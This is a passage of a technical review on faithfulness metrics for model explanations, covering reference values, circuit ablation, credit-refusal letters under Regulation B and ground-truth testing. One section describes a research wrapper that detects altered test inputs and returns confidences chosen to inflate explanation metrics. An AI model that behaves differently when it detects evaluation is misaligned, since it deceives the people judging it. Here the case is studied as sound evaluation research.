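So far, removing a fact has meant setting it to "no", but many features have no such value. An applicant always has some income, and the model still needs pixel values for any part of a photograph that is removed. The tester therefore needs a substitute, known as a reference value or baseline.

Suppose the tester replaces "no" with the average over all applicants, and half of them have moved house in the past year. C then becomes 0.5 instead of 0. The score falls only to 0.85, and the comprehensiveness of C halves from 0.3 to 0.15, though the model, the applicant and the explanation haven't changed. A value of 0.5 for C also doesn't match any real applicant. The problem is worse for A, because the bank's rule doesn't cover half a missed payment. A neural network would produce some number for it, but wouldn't have been trained on such a case.

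Bhatt and colleagues listed several candidates for the reference value, including the average of the training data and an input for which the model's output is close to zero. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the choice significantly affects the result. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) compares metrics under different reference values and advises researchers to report results with more than one.

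Petsiuk and colleagues used two reference values in the same paper. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because restoring pixels onto a plain background can create false evidence. For example, a model may classify an oval patch of photograph on a grey canvas as a balloon. For deletion, they painted removed regions a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both reasons are sensible, but they also noted that blurring gave every method a higher insertion score, and that the aim in deletion was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. The reference values are hardly neutral, because they were chosen partly for their effect on the scores.

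Removing words creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training. When the score falls, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may just be reacting badly to a strange input. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the difference between ordinary and altered inputs can be exploited to improve the metrics. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detected whether the input was an ordinary review, only the words highlighted by the explanation, or a review with those words removed. For ordinary reviews, the program returned the classifier's usual answer. For the other two, it returned whatever confidence would produce the best metric.

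The wrapper left predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews essentially unchanged, but it raised comprehensiveness on film reviews by an average of 0.59. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it. This shows that a model's behaviour on altered inputs can be almost completely unrelated to its behaviour on real ones, and the metric measures both together. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because nobody would build such a wrapper by accident.

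One remedy is to remove the supposedly important features from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. This method is called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, the gaps no longer distort its predictions. ROAR takes considerable computation, since it requires a new model for each explanation method and each fraction of features removed. Hsia and colleagues make the more basic objection that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose everyone who moves house also changes phone number, and the bank's model ignores phone numbers. A model retrained without C could learn the same thing from the phone number and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then suggest that C was unimportant, although the original model used it.

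ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original model and fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbours, plus a little noise, to make the gaps less conspicuous. This takes much less computation than retraining, and researchers still use it, for example in *H-Sets* (2026). But the better the estimate, the less information the tester has removed. Yeh and colleagues similarly argued that deleting scattered pixels loses very little information, because it can be inferred from the surrounding pixels, so they preferred to remove whole squares. The fields of a loan application have no neighbours in this sense, so a tester would need some other model of how they relate.

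A third approach takes replacements from real data, and Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of doing it. The tester can draw the missing values from applicants in general, ignoring the remaining features, which makes each value realistic but not necessarily the combination. Or the tester can draw them only from applicants who match on the remaining features, which keeps the whole application realistic. The two methods give the same results only if the features are independent. Suppose everyone who has missed both payments has also moved house recently. Matching on A and B would then always put C back, and C's comprehensiveness would be 0 even though the model adds 0.3 for it. Matching also requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is difficult when there are many.

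All these remedies make the inputs less strange, but they no longer test exactly whether the model being explained used the feature. ROAR tests whether the data contain a substitute for the feature, and matching tests how much information the feature adds to the others.

### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers who study circuits face the same choice inside the model. To test whether a circuit accounts for some behaviour, they switch off everything outside it, which they call ablation, and check whether the behaviour survives. One common formula, given in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is:

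circuit faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(full model) − m(nothing) ]

Here m is some measure of performance, and "nothing" means the model with every component switched off. A perfect circuit scores 1. In the loan example, keeping only A would score (0.7 − 0.1) / (1.0 − 0.1), or about 0.67.

A component has no natural "off" setting. Researchers can set its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on a different input, and optimal ablation uses whichever constant reduces the model's performance least.

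*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests how much this matters on the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit helps GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and reported that the circuit alone kept 87% of that preference.

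Miller and colleagues varied the details of the test. Scores were much higher when they switched off individual connections instead of whole components. When they did this only at the word positions that the circuit specified, which matched the original hypothesis most closely, the median was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices produced scores below 0%. Averaging over sentences before taking the percentage gave a lower score than averaging the percentages. They also compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure.

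Some of these choices have a right answer. For instance, a circuit defined by its connections should be tested on those connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on a task that required models to copy a sequence.

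Other choices depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". They used a tiny model built from a known program, in which one connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Both results are correct. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 decides to produce a name at all should use zero ablation, and one who wants to know how it picks between two names should use mean ablation.

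In newer work, faithfulness scores still depend on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), a circuit of 402 connections for the same name-choosing task scores 1.167 with mean ablation, 0.887 with resample ablation and 0.869 with optimal ablation. It also reproduces only 8% to 25% of the full model's mistakes, depending on the method, so a circuit can score high on faithfulness without explaining most of what the model gets wrong. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resample ablation to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python code. Under mean ablation, circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

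*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation, while acknowledging the complaint that it can push a model into unfamiliar states and remove variation the model needs. It does so partly because a stricter test was much harder for its circuits to pass. That is a practical reason for a research team to keep an imperfect method, but it would be an odd reason for a regulator to accept one.

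A better test can sometimes make the replacement value matter less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup components in GPT-2, which take over when another component stops working. They are the internal equivalent of A and B, where removing either one alone changes nothing. Ranking components by the effect of switching off each one alone identified the backups poorly, scoring between 0.603 and 0.753 depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the effect of switching each one off when others were already off scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests that part of the instability comes from testing components one at a time when the model uses them together.

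### When the metric becomes the target

If a metric measured faithfulness well, it would make sense to build explanations that maximise it. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel did this for the deletion and insertion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the image classifier unchanged and trains a second network to rank the pixels of each image. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or random noise, and adjusts the second network to keep the classifier's confidence in its original answer high.

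They believed they were the first to produce attributions by optimising these curves directly. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* had already built both metrics into training in 2023, but it trained the predictor, changing the model to suit its explanations.

Ra-NEM had the highest average score (insertion area minus deletion area) across 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, at 0.494. The next best method averaged 0.455, but on only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Ra-NEM is also very fast because it needs no separate search for each image.

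Møller and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on the reference value. On one classifier, Ra-NEM beat RISE by 0.199 when pixels were replaced with zeros, but by only 0.063 when they were replaced with a blur. The three methods they compared ranked in the same order throughout. This is only partly reassuring, because the check used the same three kinds of replacement as the training.

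A high score shows that the classifier's answer tends to stay the same when the top-ranked pixels are kept and to change when they are removed, at least with these replacements. For someone who only wants a ranking with that property, optimising the score is as legitimate as fitting a straight line by least squares. But once it has been optimised, the score is no longer independent evidence that the heat map is faithful in any wider sense. The training may also have found patches that sway the classifier only because the altered image is strange, like the oval that resembles a balloon, and the curves alone could not reveal this.

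The combined score also loses information that the separate curves contain. In the loan example, insertion minus deletion is exactly 0 for all six rankings of A, B and C. Optimising the combined score therefore cannot separate them, although the best ranking by insertion differs from the best by deletion.

The problem also occurs outside images. *DeepFaith* (2025) trained an explainer partly on a correlation like the one Bhatt and colleagues defined. On one task it scored 0.961 for faithfulness correlation, while seven established methods scored between 0.142 and 0.186. The older methods may have been that poor, but one would also expect a gap this large when only one method has been trained on the kind of measure used to score it.

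A metric that the method did not train on would be better evidence. Møller and colleagues ran one such check by replacing the classifier's learned numbers with random ones. The heat maps changed almost completely, with a correlation of only 0.051 between the old and new rankings, so they depend on what the classifier learned. Møller and colleagues add that this is unsurprising, because Ra-NEM receives each image only through the classifier's internal activity. Randomising the classifier therefore changes all of Ra-NEM's input, whether or not its original rankings were right.

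## What an explanation claims about the model

In the loan example, the letter that named the change of address scored higher on comprehensiveness, and the letter that named the missed card payment scored higher on sufficiency. Better measurement could not have shown which letter to prefer, because everything about the model was already known. It was still unclear what the bank means when it names a fact as a reason.

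Shanklin and colleagues think this is the best way to understand why faithfulness metrics disagree. In their view, everyone who asks for faithfulness wants an explanation that is accurate about the model, but the request is incomplete until somebody decides what the explanation claims. Azzolin and colleagues, whom they cite, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the conflicts between metrics. They doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for at least some graph neural networks, which process data about linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

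### Three choices behind a metric

To compare the metrics, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common form, in which a tester makes three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons)
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment)
- how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation)

In symbols:

faithfulness = A [ ℓ( s(x), s(x′) ) ], over altered inputs x′ drawn from ν

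Here s(x) is the model's score on the original input, ν is the rule that generates the altered inputs, ℓ is the assessment, and A is the aggregation, usually an average. The explanation affects ν, ℓ or both. A specification consists of the choices of ν, ℓ and A.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single comparison, but a fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour under comprehensiveness and against it under sufficiency. Faithfulness correlation uses many comparisons, one for each group of features, and aggregates them with a correlation instead of an average.

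The eight metrics fall into three groups:

| Group | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
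| Retained support and invariance | The named features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

The area over the perturbation curve comes from work on images. The tester replaces blocks of pixels with random values, starting with the most important, and averages the drops in the score. This measure uses the same assessment and aggregation as comprehensiveness and differs only in its comparisons. For the prediction gaps, the tester adds random noise to some features and measures how much the score changes in either direction, so a feature can matter even if disturbing it raises the score.

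Each group matches a different claim the bank might be making. "Your score would have been lower without the change of address" claims dependence, "the missed card payment was enough by itself for a score of 0.7" claims retained support, and "each of the three facts contributed 0.3" claims correspondence. All three are true of the same applicant. If the bank wrote out any of them in full, there would be little to dispute, but a letter that only lists facts could mean any of them.

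### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues use measurement theory from the social sciences to distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. People may hold rival concepts. For example, people who argue about how to measure fairness often disagree about what it is. They may share a concept but specify it differently for different settings. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use different instruments, as when two testers approximate the same set of comparisons in different ways. Comparing the instruments can settle only this third kind of disagreement.

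Their argument that the metrics differ in specification goes roughly as follows:

1. All eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's scores on original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy.
2. They differ in their comparisons, assessments and aggregation.
3. These differences concern what the explanation claims and how widely the claim applies, rather than what would make it true.
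4. If the metrics expressed rival concepts, they would differ in the standard of accuracy itself.
5. If they were different instruments for one target, they would approximate the same comparisons. Instead they define different quantities, each of which the common form reproduces exactly.
6. So the metrics differ in specification.

A shorter argument doesn't depend on the eight metrics. An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate only if it makes a definite claim. A set of attribution scores could be read as a prediction of how the model's output will change, a ranking of the features, or only a selection of the top few. Neither the scores nor the general demand for accuracy determines which reading is right, so the explanation's purpose and use must determine it.

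The first premise of the longer argument is the weakest. The scheme accepts a metric only if it assesses explanations using nothing about the model except its scores on the two inputs, so any metrics it accepts would share a standard based on scores. Shanklin and colleagues describe a rival concept, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. The scheme would exclude any metric based on that concept, so the absence of such metrics from the eight is not evidence that people agree.

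The rival concept matters even for a model as simple as the bank's. Suppose one program reads the card record first and, if it finds a missed payment, adds 0.6 without reading the loan record. Another program does the same in the reverse order. The two programs give every applicant the same score, so every metric in the scheme gives the same result for both. But when an applicant has missed both payments, the first program reads only the card record and the second reads only the loan record. Someone who cares about the computation would say that "missed card payment" is a true reason under the first program and a false one under the second. The CFPB's phrase "factors actually considered or scored" could support that reading.

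Researchers who look inside the model would still need a specification. Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of a circuit depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model, partly because different methods test different claims. People who study internal computation may therefore disagree with each other about the specification, as well as disagreeing about the concept with people who study behaviour.

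The fifth premise is also doubtful. A mercury thermometer responds to the expansion of a liquid and an electronic one may respond to electrical resistance, yet both measure temperature. The loan example is better evidence, because two sound thermometers in the same bath will give the same reading, whereas comprehensiveness and sufficiency give conflicting results for a model whose every score is known. A critic could reply that one of the metrics is faulty, but would then have to say what a sound metric should measure, which means choosing a specification.

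The shorter argument holds despite both objections. It shows that somebody always has to specify the claim, but not that this is the only thing people disagree about. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the three sources of disagreement can coexist, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

### The story readers supply

In their paper on highlighted words, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called faithfulness an incomplete requirement, but they completed it differently. They distinguished the causal steps by which a system reaches a decision from the intentions that people read into those steps. In their terms, an explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it describes the steps correctly and the steps behave as people expect.

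Their clearest example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system is another two-step classifier, with a selector and a predictor. The selector has learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, but also to imitate human highlighting, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So it highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor did receive only "disappointed", but a user would think the system had simply misjudged that word, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the answer.

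Jacovi and Goldberg listed claims that a reader might infer from a highlight. Some of them, such as that the highlighted words are sufficient for the decision, fit easily into the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues. Claims that the system chose the words before or after it made the decision do not, because they concern the order of steps inside the system, which the scores alone may not reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness as accuracy about the "causal chain of decision making", which is closer to the rival concept that the scheme leaves out.

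Their remedy was to reverse the steps. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words that support the decision, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the words are sufficient and that the selector chose them after the decision, but not that they are informative. In a long, mixed review of a book holder, the word "nice" might be sufficient for the predictor to answer "positive" but give the user almost no information.

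The two papers also differ over who decides what an explanation claims. Jacovi and Goldberg start from what readers will assume, and ask designers to build a system that makes those assumptions true. Shanklin and colleagues require reasons for attributing a claim to an explanation, drawn from its form, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves. Suppose an applicant reads "length of residence" as a promise that she will get the loan if she stays at her address for another year. Under the first approach, the bank has a problem if applicants commonly read the letter that way, whereas the second requires someone to show that the letter's rules or purpose support that reading. The second approach suits a standard better, because rules and purposes are public and change slowly, but a regulator would still need to know how applicants actually read the letters.

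### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Credit refusals are a good test because both the rules and their purposes are on record. Congress added the duty to give reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B puts it into effect. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty is meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to base it on race or sex. It is also meant to educate applicants, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors.

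The rules already settle part of the specification. The reasons must be accurate and include every principal factor, but the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rules do not fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

This leaves the lender to decide which factors were the principal ones. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It has four steps:

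1. Group closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in risk between the applicant and the profile among the factors. The measure of risk is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

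The researchers tried it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Their model refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. For an applicant at 29.4%, the length of her credit history accounted for 59% of the difference from the reference profile, and lenders' recent inquiries about her credit accounted for 36%. These would be the two main reasons in her letter.

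Shanklin and colleagues showed that the procedure contains an implicit test of faithfulness. For letters with a fixed number of reasons, k, it gives the same ranking as this metric:

faithfulness of a letter = correlation, over groups D of factors, between s(x) − s(x with D replaced) and (number of named factors in D) / k

Here s is the log-odds, and the tester replaces factors with their values in the reference profile. The correlation gives each group a weight proportional to 1 / [ C(m, d) × d × (m − d) ], where m is the number of factors, d is the number in the group, and C(m, d) is the number of groups of that size. The letter scores well if replacing more of its named factors correlates with larger falls in risk. This is a form of correspondence, so a bank that uses the procedure has chosen this kind of claim, even if it didn't mean to.

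### Choosing the reference profile and the factors

The reference profile in the Wells Fargo example had a favourable value for every feature and a predicted probability of default of 1.6%. The applicant had missed the cutoff by about 0.22 in log-odds, but she differed from the profile by 3.24, nearly 15 times as much. The letter would therefore mostly explain why she was not an excellent customer, although she needed to know why she had narrowly failed.

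Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cutoff because the letter explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where she fell short. They also point out that one of the CFPB's two example methods compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The argument from the letter's purpose is reasonable, but the rules support it less than Shanklin and colleagues suggest. The CFPB's other example compares her with all applicants and is equally lawful.

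The Wells Fargo researchers considered using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but this also has practical problems. The point differs from one applicant to the next, which may be hard to explain to customers, and the cutoff line is an estimate from data. The researchers also mentioned a version that changes only the features an applicant can easily improve. This would serve the educational purpose better still, but somebody would have to decide which features count as easy to improve.

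Grouping features can also change the reasons. Another applicant in the example had a predicted probability of default of 85.8%. With all ten features separate, the two largest shares belonged to the number of accounts past due and the amount past due, so a letter giving two reasons would in effect mention late payment twice. After the researchers grouped the features, late payment came first and the length of her credit history second. The share for credit history also rose from 26.5% to 30.2%, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed. This can happen because the Shapley value of a group does not generally equal the sum of its members' values, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes.

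### When two factors matter only together

The hardest choice concerns factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
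|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Suppose the applicant missed the cutoff by 3.5. Paying down her credit cards would get her the loan and clearing up her late payments would not, yet the letter lists only the late payments. If her utilisation were recorded incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

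The figures in the last column add up to 13.5, but the four factors together raised the log-odds by only 9.5, because the column counts the joint effect of 4 twice. A lender that wants to divide responsibility for the whole difference therefore has to split the 4 between factors. But the rules don't require this, since the letter doesn't have to say how much each factor contributed.

The familiar metrics also rank the pairs differently for this applicant. If the letter names late payments and inquiries, the pair the procedure chose, removing both lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Removing late payments and utilisation lowers the log-odds by 7, so that pair scores better on comprehensiveness. The procedure's pair scores best on sufficiency, because it alone keeps 5.5 of the original 9.5, more than any other pair does.

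Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem in this example but create problems in others. In the earlier loan model, correcting one missed payment changes nothing, so this rule would name only the change of address. An applicant who had missed two payments would rightly find that strange. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't propose a replacement rule.

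Both of the CFPB's example methods start from the applicant's score on each factor. A traditional scorecard gives every factor its own points, but in the joint case credit history and utilisation have a score only in combination, so neither method gives a result. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but it is unclear what that means when the examples give no result.

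The lender could instead name the combination as one reason, with a share of 4, and put it at the top of the list. That letter might well be the most informative, but it is not clear that the rules call for it. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lenders that consider bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should treat them separately. Regulators writing a rule for scorecards had little reason to consider whether two factors remain distinct when a model responds only to their combination.

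The rules require the letter to name factors the model actually used, and the educational purpose is a fairly good reason to compare the applicant with people near the cutoff. Neither determines how to treat joint effects, and the rules give only partial guidance on grouping. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation to future work.

### The law at the end of 2026

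Recent changes to US policy have left these duties in place. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2022 circular on complex algorithms. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on the sample forms for refusal letters. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a page from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of the documents. The bureau's stated policy was now generally not to issue guidance. Under Appendix C, ticking the closest reason on a sample form is still not enough if the lender actually used a different factor.

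In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B in three ways, described in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the rule drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and took effect on July 21. Two organisations sued on October 29 to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), but the suit does not concern the duty to give reasons.

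The rule also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Refusal letters mainly serve to discourage this kind of discrimination, so the argument from that purpose still holds. A lender that based a refusal on race and cited income would be giving an unfaithful explanation as well as breaking the law.

A Colorado law may soon help with part of the joint-factor problem. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, the state will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. An applicant could then find the error in her utilisation figure even if her letter named only late payments and inquiries, but she still would not know that correcting it mattered more than anything the letter mentioned.

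## Ground truth and the testing of metrics

A manufacturer can check a new thermometer by putting it in melting ice, because the temperature of melting ice is already known. To check a faithfulness metric the same way, a tester would need a trained network and an explanation of it that was certain to be right, which researchers call ground truth. Nobody has such an explanation for most trained networks, and anyone who did would have little need for the metric. Researchers have found several substitutes, but each depends on an assumption.

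### Substitutes for ground truth

One substitute is human opinion. Testers ask people to mark the parts of an input they consider relevant, or reuse labels made for another purpose, such as boxes around the objects in photographs. The German research centre DFKI points out that such labels reflect what people expect and not how the model decides, so they usually test plausibility. A faithful heat map for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would score badly against a box around the horse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) adds that a model may rely on a real pattern that experts have not noticed, and they would then reject a correct explanation. Human labels can serve as ground truth only if the model decides as the annotators do, which is one of the things an explanation is supposed to show.

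Testers can also add the distinguishing features to the data themselves. In one dataset that Haufe and colleagues describe, researchers added artificial lesions to brain scans, so they knew which pixels distinguished one class of scan from another. Judging an explanation against those pixels assumes that the classifier learned to use them and nothing else. The classifier might also use the surrounding tissue, for instance to correct for an unusually bright scan, and a faithful explanation would then have to include that tissue.

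Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create ground truth by editing a language model rather than the data. They then know which of two written explanations is faithful, and check whether a metric gives it the higher score. The quality of the test depends on whether the edit changes what the researchers meant to change and leaves the rest of the model alone.

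Knowing exactly how the bank's model works in the loan example is not enough to determine which fact the letter should cite. It does show that the model does not use the applicant's phone number, so a letter that cited it would be wrong under any interpretation. Tests that plant a known rule in a model are therefore best at catching explanations that cite something the model could not have used.

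In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation checks that need no planted answer. The first replaces a network's learned numbers with random ones, and Møller and colleagues later ran it on their own heat maps. The second retrains the network on data with shuffled labels. Some popular heat maps barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. But a program that coloured the pixels in an arbitrary pattern calculated from the network's numbers would pass the first check without explaining anything. Someone testing a metric can therefore use these checks to find a few explanations that are certainly bad, but not to confirm that any explanation is good.

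The newest substitute for ground truth is a set of tasks whose outputs reveal the computation behind them. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, object that most papers introducing a metric for chains of thought report only its scores or compare it with earlier metrics. They built 13 tasks whose outputs show which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. For example, a puzzle could be designed so that each way of solving it leads to a different answer. They then labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful, and most existing metrics did little better than chance at telling them apart. These tasks are probably the closest anyone has come to a fixed reference point for testing metrics, but the labels are right only if no other computation could have produced the same output. The answers to most questions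 people ask a language model don't reveal how it reached them, and a metric might behave differently on those questions.

### Many explanations for one network

All these substitutes assume that there is one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

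The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR. An average of 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A group counted as a match only if altering it had the same effect as altering the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

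Having several explanations of one model is harmless when they differ only in level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that people can describe a circuit at different levels of detail, and that the circuit itself always counts as one interpretation. For example, "late payment" and "missed card payment or missed loan payment" can both describe the bank's model correctly. Méloux and colleagues excluded such differences by fixing the level of detail. Most of their explanations were incompatible, because they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

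The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding operations beyond the fourth did not reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

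This is partly because the test is lenient. A circuit passes if it could do the task alone, whether or not the full network relies on it. In the loan example, each missed payment alone is enough for a score of 0.7, so both would pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would also require a reason for leaving out everything else. But leniency can't explain all of it, since the search that started from algorithms intervened on the neurons and still found 159 matches. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

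Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. A court that wants to know which factors a model considered could not, if the explanations named different factors. The networks in question are toys, and nobody can enumerate the circuits in a large language model to see whether it has the same problem. If it does, a bad score on a metric would still be grounds for rejecting an explanation, but a perfect score could show only that the explanation is one of those that fit.

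*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about rankings of features. Suppose length of residence and length of time with the same phone number carry almost the same information. A bank that trains its model twice may get one version that relies more on residence and another, equally accurate, that relies more on the phone number. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each version, so it cannot also stay the same across versions unless it is allowed to leave the two features tied. This is a problem for a bank that retrains its model every month and wants its letters to stay consistent, but the bank can still rank the features of any one version faithfully.

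### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Some attribution methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem to make up for the lack of ground truth. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of the most popular guarantees do not help with a question that users often ask, namely what would happen to the output if a feature changed a little. The theorem covers any method with both of these properties:

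- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some reference inputs.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

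The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference values lie outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that, for any behaviour within that range, the set of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

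Now suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it", and sees only the attribution. Call the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true the specificity, and the chance of rejecting it when the second is true the sensitivity, taking the worst case over all the possible models each time. Then, however the user decides:

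specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin.

Two simple models show why. Each gives an approval score based on income alone, and the reference income is $20,000.

| Income | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reference) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $28,000 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| $30,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
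| $31,000 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in both models, but another $1,000 would help the applicant under model 1 and hurt her under model 2. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours and any attribution value.

Attributions can still be useful and faithful. The 0.20 correctly describes how the applicant's score differs from the score at the reference income, and it misleads only if someone reads it as a prediction about the next $1,000. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and it does not apply if the model is known to be linear. For small enough changes, the gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

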